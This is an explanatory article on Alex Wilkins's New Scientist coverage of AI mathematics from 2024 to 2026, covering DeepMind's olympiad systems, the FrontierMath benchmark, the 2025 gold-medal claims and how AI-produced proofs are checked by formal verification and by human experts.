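# Alex Wilkins's New Scientist reporting on AI and mathematics, 2024 to 2026

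## Who Alex Wilkins is, and how a claim that AI solved a problem can be checked

Alex Wilkins is a news reporter at New Scientist, a science and technology magazine, where he covers physics, space and artificial intelligence. Between 2024 and 2026 he reported on AI systems that solve mathematics problems, as the field moved from school competitions to questions that professional mathematicians had failed to answer for decades. In July 2024 a Google DeepMind system scored at silver-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students. A year later Google DeepMind and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, both announced gold-medal scores. In November 2026 a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, working with its Claude model, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859.

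Most of these stories began with an announcement from the company that built the system. A reporter then has to find out, often within a day, who outside the company has looked at the mathematics and exactly what they looked at.

### Wilkins's work at New Scientist

Wilkins has a physics degree from King's College London and a master's in digital journalism from Goldsmiths, University of London, according to Live Forever Club's *Alex Wilkins*, a profile dated February 2025 on a membership website. At the time, he wrote a bimonthly column on AI research, discussed his stories on the podcast New Scientist Weekly and interviewed scientists for another podcast, Intelligence Squared. According to Kirker Holidays' *Alex Wilkins*, he also lectures on the travel company's tours and has worked in science and technology journalism for more than six years.

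Mathematics is a small part of his work. On the social network Bluesky, Wilkins (2025) lists his subjects as "physics, space and tech", and his posts that year range from asteroids to a jacket that thins when its wearer sweats. Some of these stories, like the AI ones, involve claims that are hard to verify. After astronomers reported possible signs of life on the planet K2-18b in April 2025, he wrote that "sensational claims of life on another planet are just that - claims". He added that confirmation would require independent groups, more data and serious consideration of non-biological explanations. By late July, he reported that the signs had almost disappeared.

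His pieces on AI and mathematics include:

- 13 April 2024: *Proof of intelligence?*, a four-page feature
- July 2024: a news story on Google DeepMind's silver-medal score
- August 2025: *AIs score top marks in mathematics*, a news story in the print magazine
- 2026: an interview with the mathematician Thomas Bloom, after an OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture from 1946

New Scientist's feature *Proof of intelligence?* (2024) came out three months before the silver-medal score. It mentioned a forecast by some experts that a superhuman AI mathematician would exist by 2026, but treated the forecast as uncertain. It also discussed formal proof, the technique that much of the later checking would depend on.

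By March 2026, Wilkins was calling AI mathematics "one of the most remarkable stories" he had ever worked on. He said this as the guest on the New Scientist podcast episode *Mathematics is Undergoing the Biggest Change in its History* (2026). More than a third of the episode's discussion of mathematics was about how people can tell that an AI system's answers are not hallucinations, and about the case for formal proof.

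Other New Scientist writers also cover AI and mathematics, so a story in the magazine on the subject is not necessarily by Wilkins. For example, Stokel-Walker (2024) reported on a different company's system that November in *Meta AI tackles impossible maths*.

### The olympiad as a test

The IMO has six problems, split evenly between two sessions of four and a half hours each. Each problem is worth seven points, for a maximum of 42. Contestants write out proofs, and the markers, called coordinators, give part marks for real progress but little for an answer without an argument.

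Medals depend on how the other contestants did, because the organisers set the boundaries after marking so that roughly half the contestants receive a medal and about one in twelve gets gold. At the 2024 contest in Bath, 609 students from 108 countries won 58 golds, 123 silvers and 145 bronzes. Gold required 29 points. DeepMind's system scored 28, with four complete solutions and no points on the other two problems. A score several points lower would also have counted as "silver-medal level".

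The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a school contest, is useful for testing AI partly because its problems are new each July, so a model cannot simply have learned the solutions from its training data. A model's score of 28, for example, can also be compared with the scores of several hundred gifted teenagers who sat the same paper. And the contest asks for proofs, which are what working mathematicians produce. A news report carried by Predictive Analytics World described companies as racing to build machines that can prove substantial research results, with the IMO as a benchmark on the way and a "grand challenge" in its own right. Scientific American's *Google's AI Can Beat the Smartest High Schoolers in Math* mentioned a US$5-million prize for AI at the olympiad.

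The IMO cannot test research ability, because every problem on the exam has already been solved with school-level tools. Unlike a contestant, a mathematician working on an open problem does not know that a fairly short solution exists, and may not even know whether the statement is true.

### Proofs for people and proofs for software

A natural-language proof is one written in ordinary mathematical prose. The proof that the sum of two even numbers is even fits on one line. If m = 2a and n = 2b, then m + n = 2(a + b), which is twice a whole number. A reader follows the steps, supplies what the writer left out (a and b are whole numbers, and so is their sum) and accepts the proof.

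A formal proof leaves nothing for the reader to supply. Here is the same theorem in Lean, the programming language in which mathematicians now write most formal proofs:

```
theorem even_sum (m n a b : Int) (hm : m = 2 * a) (hn : n = 2 * b) :
    ∃ c, m + n = 2 * c := ⟨a + b, by omega⟩
```

The code before := states the claim. For any four whole numbers a, b, m and n (Int is short for integers), if m is twice a and n is twice b, then m + n is twice some whole number c. The code after := is the proof. It uses a + b as c, then calls omega, a built-in procedure for simple arithmetic, to confirm that the two sides are equal. Lean returns an error if a + b is changed to a − b.

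The London Institute for Mathematical Sciences' *AI and the formalisation of mathematics* (2026) describes software that checks a proof line by line and, unlike a human reader, never accepts a step because it looks plausible. This matters for AI because language models are very good at writing plausible text. DeepMind's 2024 system wrote most of its olympiad solutions in the formal language Lean, but the 2025 systems wrote theirs in prose. Wilkins reported that the change raised concern about how well their output could be verified, and that experts wanted more detail and formal proofs.

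Translating existing mathematics into Lean, known as formalisation, is laborious because somebody has to spell out every step that the original author thought obvious. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, is leading an effort to formalise Fermat's last theorem, whose accepted proof fills about 130 pages, according to Science News' *Math long resisted a digital disruption. AI is poised to change that*. AI is now reducing this work. Ornes (2026), in *The Great Disruption*, described systems that combine a language model with a proof checker to translate automatically.

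### What each kind of check can establish

In official grading, the IMO's own coordinators mark an AI system's answers. This establishes that the answers deserve their points by the standard the students faced, as judged by people with no stake in the company. It does not establish that the system worked under the students' conditions, because nobody from the contest supervises it as invigilators supervise the students. The coordinators see only the finished script, so they cannot tell whether it was the first attempt or the best of many.

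A laboratory can also choose its own markers. In 2024 DeepMind chose Tim Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, and Joseph Myers, who had helped to select that year's problems. Few people are better placed to spot a gap in a proof, and there is no good reason to doubt the 28 points. The weakness is that the company decides whether to have the work marked at all and whether to release the result, so a poor score can go unreported. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed* noted that in the summer of 2025 several companies "quietly tested" new models on a computerised approximation of the exam.

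Anyone can download a Lean file and run the check, so it no longer matters who marks the proof. If the software accepts the proof, the conclusion follows from the assumptions. People still have to read the claim itself. Suppose the example above had ended with "∃ c, m + n = c". Lean would accept a proof of that too, but the statement means only that the sum of two numbers is a number. For a famous conjecture, the claim may rest on dozens of definitions, and an error in any of them would leave a correct proof of the wrong theorem. Checking a page or two of definitions is still far less work than checking the proof.

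A computer check also doesn't explain why the theorem is true. Pagel (2026) recounts in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came as a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean. Someone reading a line a second, day and night, would need more than six months to get through the code. An opinion article in The Spectator Australia raised the concern that once software has certified a result, people lose the incentive to look for a proof they can follow. This concern predates language models. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four colour theorem, which says that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that no neighbouring regions share one. Mathematicians objected to the amount of code but slowly accepted the proof. New Scientist's *How to be OK with AI* (2026) offered this history as a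 model for other fields.

Peer review, in which specialists read a paper before a journal publishes it, is slow by comparison. Google DeepMind announced its silver-medal score on 25 July 2024. Nature published the method behind AlphaProof, one of the two systems involved, on 12 November 2025, according to a note the company added to *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). That was almost sixteen months later, and the gold-medal announcements came in between. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reported in February 2026 that no major journal had yet published a proof citing language models. A reporter covering AI and mathematics will therefore almost never have a refereed paper to rely on.

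A referee's approval isn't final either. In March 2025 Wilkins reposted a colleague's summary of a New Scientist story about the quantum computing company D-Wave, which had claimed its machines could do things no ordinary computer could. The paper making that claim passed peer review, but in the same week two other teams said that ordinary computers had caught up.

Scrutiny by specialists in the problem's field is quicker than peer review and, unlike Lean, can establish whether a result is new. In 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that the company's GPT-5 model had solved ten open Erdős problems, from a public list of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had found solutions that were already in print. Bloom, who runs the website that tracks the problems, called the claim a "dramatic misrepresentation", according to Smithsonian magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over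 a Famous Problem for 80 Years*. Formal proofs of all ten would have passed every computer check, but the claim would still have been wrong because the problems had already been solved.

OpenAI instead had outside mathematicians check the proof of its 2026 result on the 1946 conjecture, and they wrote a companion paper explaining it, according to its announcement. One contributor, Will Sawin of Princeton University, soon used the same approach to get a better result than the model's. Improving on a result this way is about the best sign that people have understood the proof. However, this kind of checking needs willing experts, who are scarce. In October 2026, Quanta Magazine's *What's up in Mathematics* singled out one AI proof because human experts had unpacked it, "unlike other recent AI proofs".

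Benchmarks with secret problems measure how good a system is in general, not whether one proof is right. FrontierMath, which the research group Epoch AI launched in November 2024, consists of unpublished problems at expert level. Secrecy guards against models memorising the answers, and a fixed set of problems lets people compare models. But outsiders cannot inspect the questions, so they have to trust whoever keeps them, and a laboratory that sees them in advance spoils the test. FrontierMath also uses a computer to mark only the final answers, so a model that guesses a pattern correctly scores the same as one that could prove it.

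### Computing power and human help

A proof's correctness doesn't depend on how it was produced, and correctness may be enough for mathematics. But judging an AI system also requires knowing how the proof was produced, because the same proof could have cost ten dollars or a million, and a mathematician might have spent weeks steering the model towards it.

The 2024 olympiad score omits details of how DeepMind's system achieved it. Axios' *Google DeepMind AI becoming a math whiz* (2024) reported from the company's briefing that the system solved one problem in minutes but took up to three days over others. Students had four and a half hours for three problems. People had also translated the questions into Lean before the system started. Markers could not have worked out the system's computing time from the scripts, but DeepMind was open about it, and the later paper in Nature repeated that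 the score came "after several days of computation", as quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad*.

Companies have often disclosed less. For the 1946 conjecture, OpenAI published a rewritten summary of the model's reasoning and a proof that mathematicians had rewritten, but not the original output. Rodrigo Ochigame, a historian of computing at Leiden University, complained that the company had revealed nothing about its methods, prompts, training data or computing resources, according to Smithsonian magazine. First Proof, a challenge that set AI systems unpublished research questions in early 2026, had a similar problem. Companies entered their best models along with "a lot of mathematicians on staff", the reporter Joseph Howlett said in Scientific American's *Is AI solving proofs—or just dividing our opinions?*, and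 in some cases outsiders could not see the full exchanges between the models and the mathematicians.

Fixing the conditions in advance avoids this problem. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) does this with 68 Erdős problems that were still open in August 2026. The problems are public, but nobody has a solution that could leak. Each model works alone, must give its proof or disproof in Lean, and may spend up to $300 per problem. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%). This result doesn't show much about what a laboratory could do with a bigger budget and help from its own mathematicians, but readers know that the two solutions cost at most $300 each and that no person helped produce them.

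## 2024: AlphaGeometry, AlphaProof and the silver-medal score

In January 2024, Google DeepMind published AlphaGeometry, a program that proves theorems about points, lines and circles. In July it ran an improved version and a new system called AlphaProof on that month's olympiad problems, and together they achieved a silver-medal score. New Scientist covered both results, and Wilkins wrote the July story.

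### How AlphaGeometry finds a proof

AlphaGeometry combines a rule-based engine with a language model. The engine starts from the facts in the problem and deduces everything that follows by fixed rules of geometry and by algebra on angles, ratios and lengths. If this doesn't produce a proof, the language model proposes something to add to the drawing. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the easy theorem that if triangle ABC has two equal sides, AB = AC, then the angles at B and C are equal.

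1. The engine deduces what it can about A, B and C, and runs out of new facts before it reaches the conclusion.
2. The language model proposes a new point D, the midpoint of BC.
3. The engine runs again, now with BD = DC. Triangles ABD and ACD have three pairs of equal sides (AB and AC, BD and DC, and AD, which they share), so their angles at B and C are equal. D lies on the line BC, so these are also the angles of the original triangle.

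Harder problems take more rounds. For one problem from the 2015 olympiad, the language model had to add three points. A useless suggestion wastes time but cannot put a false step into the proof, because the engine does all the deducing.

Choosing a point is hard because there are infinitely many options, and very few geometry proofs exist in a form that a computer can learn from. Trinh and colleagues therefore generated their own proofs. They produced nearly a billion random figures, had the engine deduce facts about them, and traced each fact back to the parts of the figure it depended on. Some proofs used a point that wasn't needed to state the theorem, just as D isn't needed to state that two angles are equal. The language model learned from these proofs which additions are useful. After removing duplicates, the team had 100 million theorems with proofs, 9 million of which used at least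 one extra point.

### The January result: 25 problems out of 30

In tests, AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from olympiads since 2000. The best earlier program, which turns geometry into polynomial equations, solved 10, and the average gold medallist would have solved about 26.

The comparison with the earlier program makes the language model look more important than it was. Without the language model, the new engine solved 14 problems on its own and 18 with a set of hand-written tricks for adding points to a diagram. With the language model it solved 25, which is 11 more than the engine alone and 7 more than the engine with the tricks.

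The comparison with gold medallists is also rough. Trinh and colleagues converted the students' marks into fractions of a problem, so four points out of seven counted as 0.57, while the program got either 0 or 1. They also left out geometry problems that their specialised language could not express, about a quarter of those they considered, and problems that mix geometry with counting. Google DeepMind later put the first AlphaGeometry's success rate at 53% of all olympiad geometry problems from the previous 25 years, well below the 83% (25 out of 30) it scored on the selected problems. Looking back a year later, Scientific American described that version as performing at the level of a silver medallist.

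The coach of the US olympiad team recommended full marks for AlphaGeometry's proofs from the 2000 and 2015 contests, where it had solved every geometry problem. Evan Chen, a former olympiad gold medallist who evaluated some of the output, called it "both verifiable and clean", according to Understanding AI's *A DeepMind AI rivals the world's smartest high schoolers at geometry*. Earlier software often produced geometry proofs that people struggled to follow.

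Gregor Dolinar, the president of the IMO, called the results "stunning and breathtaking". Yang-Hui He of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences was more cautious in New Scientist's January story. He said that to discover new mathematics, AlphaGeometry would need access to far more mathematical knowledge and would have to be able to tell whether a theorem is provable or interesting. Both comments appear in the London Institute's *AI at the Olympiad*. They are compatible, since Dolinar was talking about contest problems and Yang-Hui He about research. Yang-Hui He's requirements are specific enough to be used to assess later systems.

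### How AlphaProof works

AlphaGeometry relies on an engine that can work out the consequences of a figure within minutes. Such an engine is difficult to build for other fields, so DeepMind used Lean for algebra and number theory. In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) adapted AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself.

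AlphaProof's neural network reads an unfinished Lean proof, suggests commands to try next, such as omega in the earlier example about even numbers, and estimates how many steps remain. A search program tries the suggestions in Lean, discards any that Lean rejects and continues from the most promising of the rest. If a command splits the goal into several smaller ones, AlphaProof has to prove them all, so the search concentrates on whichever looks hardest. When the search finds a complete proof, the network trains on that proof to improve its later suggestions.

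A theorem prover needs many different problems to practise on, whereas a chess program can always start from the same position. To supply them, a version of Google's Gemini model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements, producing many versions of each problem. Some translations were wrong, but this did little harm because AlphaProof tries either to prove or to disprove each statement, so it can practise on mistranslated problems too.

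For a very hard problem, AlphaProof does a second round of training on that problem alone. A language model writes hundreds of thousands of variants, such as special cases, generalisations and possible intermediate steps, and AlphaProof practises on these until it proves the original or runs out of time. Lemmata's *alphaproof and the imo* explains that the changes to the network apply only to that problem. This second round took most of the computing time at the olympiad.

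### The July result and Wilkins's story

The two systems solved four of the six problems at the 2024 contest:

| Problem | Area | Solved by | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Algebra | AlphaProof | 2–3 days |
| 2 | Number theory | AlphaProof | 2–3 days |
| 3 | Combinatorics | Neither | – |
| 4 | Geometry | AlphaGeometry 2 | 19 seconds |
| 5 | Combinatorics | Neither | – |
| 6 | Algebra | AlphaProof | 2–3 days |

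Only five of the 609 students solved Problem 6. Tim Gowers and Joseph Myers, the markers DeepMind had chosen, gave all four solutions full marks, for a total of 28. The two unsolved problems were both in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things. Students can earn a point or two for a good idea even if they don't solve a problem, but AlphaProof produces only complete proofs. One point on either problem would have raised the score to 29, the gold threshold.

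Scientific American's *AI Reaches Silver-Medal Level at This Year's Math Olympiad* (2024) reported that the best student, Haojia Shi of China, got everything right in the contest's nine hours. DeepMind's announcement disclosed the system's times and the manual translation into Lean. It also quoted Gowers, who was very impressed that the program had found a "non-obvious construction". On Twitter, Gowers added that the students "would undoubtedly have scored higher" if they had had as much time per problem as the system took. He still thought the result was well beyond what earlier theorem provers could do, and he expected the times to come down. PC Gamer's *Google's AI solved four out of six problems* reported these tweets, which were not in the announcement.

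Wilkins's story compared the July result with AlphaGeometry's in January. He noted that DeepMind had not tested AlphaGeometry in a live contest and that the system handled only geometry. The developers had assembled the January test from old problems, leaving out those their program could not read, whereas the IMO chose the July problems, and nobody could have trained on the solutions. Geometry was also worth only seven of the 42 points in 2024, so a geometry program could not have come near a medal by itself. The July result overcame both limits, so naming them helped readers see what was new about the silver-medal score.

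In its announcement, DeepMind also mentioned a third system, which worked in ordinary language and needed no translation into Lean. DeepMind had tried it on the same six problems and said the results "showed great promise", but gave no score, so outsiders could not judge them. This detail turned out to be important because the system with which DeepMind reached a gold-medal score a year later also wrote in prose.

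### What the Nature paper added

The paper by Hubert and colleagues appeared in Nature in November 2025, and it answers several questions that the announcement had left open.

DeepMind had stopped AlphaProof's main training and fixed its settings before the problems came out. It had also agreed in advance that Gowers and Myers would judge any solutions. This makes the score more trustworthy than one from a company that looks for markers only after seeing a good result.

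The help with translation mattered less than it first appeared. Gowers and Myers had told DeepMind that they cared mainly about whether the system could solve the problems, not whether it could translate them. As a side experiment, DeepMind ran its automatic translator, which correctly translated Problems 1, 2 and 6, the three that AlphaProof solved. The human experts had the most trouble with Problem 5, which they failed to put into Lean on the first day and AlphaProof never solved.

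AlphaProof had more help with finding the answers. Four of the problems asked for an answer as well as a proof. Problem 1, for instance, asked for every real number α such that

⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋

is a multiple of n for every positive whole number n, where the brackets mean rounding down. Lean can check a proof only once somebody has proposed an answer. In July 2024 DeepMind had credited AlphaProof with "determining the answer", but the paper explains that Gemini, which could also run computer code, proposed 500 candidates for each problem. AlphaProof then tried to refute them. "All whole numbers", for example, fails at α = 1 and n = 2, because 1 + 2 = 3 is not a multiple of 2. (The correct answer is the even whole numbers.) In ten minutes or less per candidate, AlphaProof eliminated 99% of the wrong answers to Problem 1 and 98% of those to Problem 2, but only 7% of those to Problem 6.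 The silver-medal score therefore belongs to three AI systems, one of which was a general-purpose language model.

AlphaProof's failures in combinatorics reflected a broader weakness. At the setting that used the most computing power, it solved 76% of past olympiad problems in number theory and 73% in algebra, but only 20% in combinatorics. Across 258 past non-geometry problems, it solved 33% with two minutes on a single chip and 58% with an average of 500 chip-days per problem. The main training took about 80,000 chip-days, and translating the practice problems took about 100,000 more. Hubert and colleagues accept that training on this scale is probably beyond most academic groups. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) compares AlphaProof to "national laboratory-level" equipment.

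Parts of the paper were out of date when it was published. It includes the statement that "the IMO has so far remained out of reach for current LLMs" (large language models), although Google DeepMind itself had announced a gold-medal score with an LLM four months earlier.

Hubert and colleagues also acknowledge that contest problems draw on a fixed stock of concepts, while research mathematicians keep adding new ones. They list a sense of what is interesting among the open questions. In January 2024, Yang-Hui He had named this as one of the things missing. AlphaProof had made progress on his other points. It could draw on Lean's large library of existing mathematics, and it could sometimes establish whether a statement was provable by proving or disproving it.

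### Mathematicians try AlphaProof

Alex Kontorovich, a number theorist at Rutgers University, tried AlphaProof in May 2025 on a project to formalise results about prime numbers. He needed to show that the Riemann zeta function, which encodes how the primes are distributed, has an absolute value of at least 1 close to s = 1. A mathematician sees this immediately, because the function grows without limit as s approaches 1. Writing out every step is harder, even though Lean's library already contained the theorem needed. AlphaProof found a proof that Lean accepted, though Kontorovich (2025), in *The Shape of Math To Come*, called it "barely comprehensible", even to an expert. He didn't mind, since he already knew the statement was true and only wanted to move on to the next one.

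Kontorovich was especially impressed because, he wrote, AlphaProof had trained only on school olympiad problems. But AlphaProof developer Thomas Hubert and his colleagues report that the network had also learned from about 300,000 steps in human-written proofs from Lean's library, which covers far more than school mathematics. Kontorovich describes just one success, from a session with Hubert. It is good evidence that AlphaProof could take over a tedious step in a professional's work, but it doesn't show how often.

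By 2026 DeepMind had made AlphaProof one component of a larger system, AlphaProof Nexus, in which a Gemini model plans a proof and can pass the pieces to AlphaProof. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which AlphaProof proved every piece but one. Gemini broke the remaining piece into three smaller ones, which AlphaProof then proved. According to Aarhus University, where he works, Gergely Bérczi was the first research mathematician to use the system, and he chose suitable problems and checked the solutions. He is also a co-author of the paper, so his use of the system wasn't an independent test.

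One of these collaborations shows how much can depend on the statement given to Lean. The system solved a problem from the mathematician Ben Green's well-known list of open problems for real-valued functions, but Green then clarified that he had meant complex-valued ones. The system couldn't settle that version straight away, but numerical calculations turned up a possible counterexample. After the researchers wrote the claim in Lean, the system proved that the counterexample worked.

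It is less clear how much AlphaProof itself contributes. The full system solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems. Tsoukalas and colleagues then gave those nine to a much simpler program, in which Gemini writes Lean and corrects its errors without AlphaProof. It solved all nine, although the harder ones cost more. The team did not run it on the other 344, so nobody knows whether it would have solved any that the full system missed.

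Other provers had caught up by then. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists two, including the open-source Numina-Lean-Agent, that solved all 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam competition, a notoriously hard contest for undergraduates. AlphaProof's best result on past Putnam problems was 56%.

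## November 2024 to July 2025: FrontierMath and the gold-medal claims

In November 2024, less than four months after DeepMind's silver-medal score, Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, a benchmark much harder than the olympiad. Tim Gowers, who had marked DeepMind's olympiad answers, looked at some of the research-level problems and said he had no idea how to solve them. The following July, Google DeepMind and OpenAI announced gold-medal scores at the 2025 olympiad. Wilkins covered the olympiad claims but seems not to have written about FrontierMath.

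### How FrontierMath works

More than 60 mathematicians helped create the benchmark, and a typical problem takes a specialist hours or days. In *FrontierMath*, Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) explain that every problem has a definite answer, such as a large whole number or a matrix, so a short program can mark it. The chance of guessing the answer without doing the mathematics is meant to be below 1%. Models can write and run Python code while they work. They earn one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise, however good their reasoning.

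The problems come in four tiers:

- Tier 1: hard undergraduate and olympiad-style problems, some needing more advanced tools
- Tier 2: problems for advanced graduate students
- Tier 3: exploratory problems like those early in a doctorate
- Tier 4: research-level problems, which Epoch added in July 2025

For Tier 4, professors and postdoctoral researchers typically spent a few weeks on a small research project and turned the result into a question with a checkable answer.

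At the launch, Epoch tested six models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None solved more than 2% of the problems, although the best models were scoring above 90% on older mathematics benchmarks. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had scored 25%. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* quotes OpenAI's later report that the smaller o3-mini solved over 32% on the first attempt when told to use Python.

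### OpenAI's access to the problems

Epoch AI first acknowledged OpenAI's support for FrontierMath on the day of the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems knew nothing about this support, according to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Epoch confirmed in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI also had the solutions, except for 50 that Epoch was arranging to hold back.

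Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch apologised in a reply to the LessWrong post. He said the contract had prevented Epoch from naming OpenAI until around the time of the o3 launch, and that Epoch should have pushed harder for permission to tell the contributors. OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally.

Several people replied that a ban on training would not remove OpenAI's advantage. A company that can run the test whenever it likes can try many versions of a model and keep developing the ones that score best. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed the 25% score was genuine but said Epoch could not vouch for it before testing o3 on problems OpenAI had not seen.

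A later result suggests that OpenAI's access to the problems did not help much. OpenAI has 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, and Epoch AI withholds the other 20. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems over two runs, including five of the withheld ones. That is 25% of the withheld problems and 11% of the others, the opposite of what one would expect if the model had benefited from the answers. But eight problems is a small sample, and the result is not direct evidence about o3's score.

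### From 2% to saturation

When Tier 4 opened in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. By September 2026, OpenAI was reporting a score of 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra on a revised version, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). After Astra solved the last unsolved problem, Epoch declared the tier saturated because models had now solved every problem at least once.

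Epoch revised the benchmark because it contained far more errors than the launch review had suggested. That review, a second check of a sample, had found errors in about one problem in 20. In June 2026, Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12, or 42% in all, according to the change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Some of the low early scores may therefore have been slight underestimates, since a model can lose a point for correctly answering a badly worded question. The revised Tier 4 has 41 private problems, so a score of 97.6% means solving 40 of them.

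Jay Pantone of Marquette University, who wrote the last unsolved problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close to his own. The score alone does not capture this difference. When Tier 4 opened, models had solved three of its problems, relying on assumptions that were correct but not properly justified.

### Two gold-medal scores in three days

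The olympiad requires proofs, so a model cannot score well by finding the right number alone. On 19 July 2025, Alexander Wei of OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved five of that year's six problems, for 35 points out of 42. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later for an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini spends longer reasoning. Both models read the official questions and wrote proofs in ordinary language.

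| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 19 July | 21 July |
| Markers | Three former IMO medallists | IMO coordinators |
| Stated time | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | Within the 4.5-hour limit |
| Stated help | No tools or internet | A collection of good solutions to other problems, and general hints |

OpenAI described its conditions in an announcement reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*. Luong and Lockhart (2025) described DeepMind's in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. They also quote IMO president Gregor Dolinar, who said the graders found the solutions "clear, precise and most of them easy to follow".

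Some people thought OpenAI should have waited longer before taking attention away from the students. Oliver Nash, who had worked on DeepMind's 2024 attempt, wrote in the Lean community's thread *openai claiming gold medal results* (Jiang, 2025) that his team had promised to share nothing until that year's contest was over. He called the olympiad "a kids event" and said the students deserved time to celebrate. In response to such criticism, Noam Brown of OpenAI said the company had announced its score after the award ceremony and that nobody had asked it to wait longer (replies collected in Willison, 2025).

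Brown also said OpenAI had not entered officially because it was working on reasoning in ordinary language and nobody had offered it an ordinary-language option. The IMO had invited the company about two months before the contest to enter a version that used Lean, and OpenAI declined. Dolinar said companies had asked the IMO to grade their answers officially. The two accounts are compatible if official grading was available mainly to companies that asked for it.

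### What changes without a proof checker

Lean checked every step of AlphaProof's work, so AlphaProof could fail to find a proof but could not present a false step as true. Deep Think works out several possible solutions in parallel, then combines or chooses between them before writing its answer. DeepMind had also given it extra training on multi-step reasoning and theorem proving. This process does not guarantee that the final proof is correct, so a person has to check it.

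The change had practical benefits. Deep Think needed no translation into Lean, and it finished within the students' time limit instead of taking days.

Losing the computer check did little harm for five olympiad answers, because the IMO has experienced markers who already know the problems well. A participant in the online discussion *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* explained that a clean proof along expected lines is quick to mark, but that with a messy or unusual one, coordinators have to work out whether it is valid and how serious any gaps are. Both companies also posted their answers online, so outsiders could read them.

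In research mathematics, there may be no known solution to compare a proof with, and only a few people may be able to judge it. Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, said in Scientific American that she had found chatbots mostly right on standard topics but "subtly wrong at the cutting edge". Every model she asked about one question in her own field wrongly applied a fact about ordinary categories (a kind of abstract mathematical structure) to certain infinite-dimensional ones. Riehl noticed the mistake because she is an expert on them, but someone from another field could easily have believed the answer.

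Riehl reported that in 2025 the start-up Harmonic posted formal proofs in Lean of five of the six problems, and that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, reached silver-medal level with four. These systems needed specially written versions of the questions and took days. Harmonic's result suggests that a company willing to wait could still solve as many problems as Google DeepMind and OpenAI while having a computer check every step.

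### Wilkins's story

Wilkins's story came out on 22 July, the day after DeepMind's announcement, and a version appeared in the print magazine in August. He reported that the companies presented the scores as a milestone, but that some mathematicians were more cautious because the companies had revealed so little about how the models worked and how they had obtained the results. He explained the move from a programming language to ordinary prose and why it made the answers harder to verify.

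The story raised doubts about whether the proofs were correct and how the models had produced them. There was already fairly little doubt about correctness, because IMO coordinators had confirmed DeepMind's five solutions and anyone who doubted OpenAI's markers could read its proofs. The formal proofs that experts wanted would have removed the remaining doubt about correctness, but would not have shown how many attempts a model made, how much computing power it used or whether a person helped.

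According to Free Malaysia Today's *Humans beat AI gold-level score at top maths contest* (2025), Dolinar said the IMO's organisers could not verify the computing power used, rule out human involvement or confirm that the results were reproducible. DeepMind's announcement has "officially" in its title, but according to a note at the end, the IMO checked only the submitted answers, not the system or process behind them. Official grading therefore made DeepMind's score more trustworthy than OpenAI's, but only as a mark for the proofs.

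One of the IMO's graders went further in *IMO 2025* (2025), describing how company representatives approached graders with laptops and asked them to mark a model's solutions on the spot. The grader wanted someone outside the companies to set and publish the conditions for such tests. IOI's *IC 2025 Jul minutes* (2025), from the committee that runs the informatics olympiad, record a member warning about the "immense backlash" over AI companies at the IMO. Some AI companies had already received invitations to compete at the informatics olympiad without the committee's involvement, and members were discussing compensation and the need to include the committee in the plans.

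The South China Morning Post's *Google and OpenAI’s AI models win milestone gold* gave more space to what might come next. It reported a forecast from Junehyuk Jung, a mathematician at Brown University, that AI was less than a year away from helping to solve open research problems. The newspaper identified Jung as a visiting researcher at DeepMind. DeepMind also named him in its announcement as one of the leads and key contributors, so he was talking about his own team's work. But his forecast proved right ten months later, when an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture from 1946. The forecast gave readers a better idea of how quickly the field was moving than Wilkins's emphasis on missing details, which better reflected what outsiders could establish in July 2025.

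### How much the test conditions matter

Terence Tao, a Fields medallist who won an IMO gold medal as a child, pointed out at the time that what an AI system can do depends on how people test it. As an example, Riehl said that models often write several solutions and submit the one they rate highest. This is like letting a group of students work separately, compare answers and hand in only the best one, which would probably raise the students' scores too.

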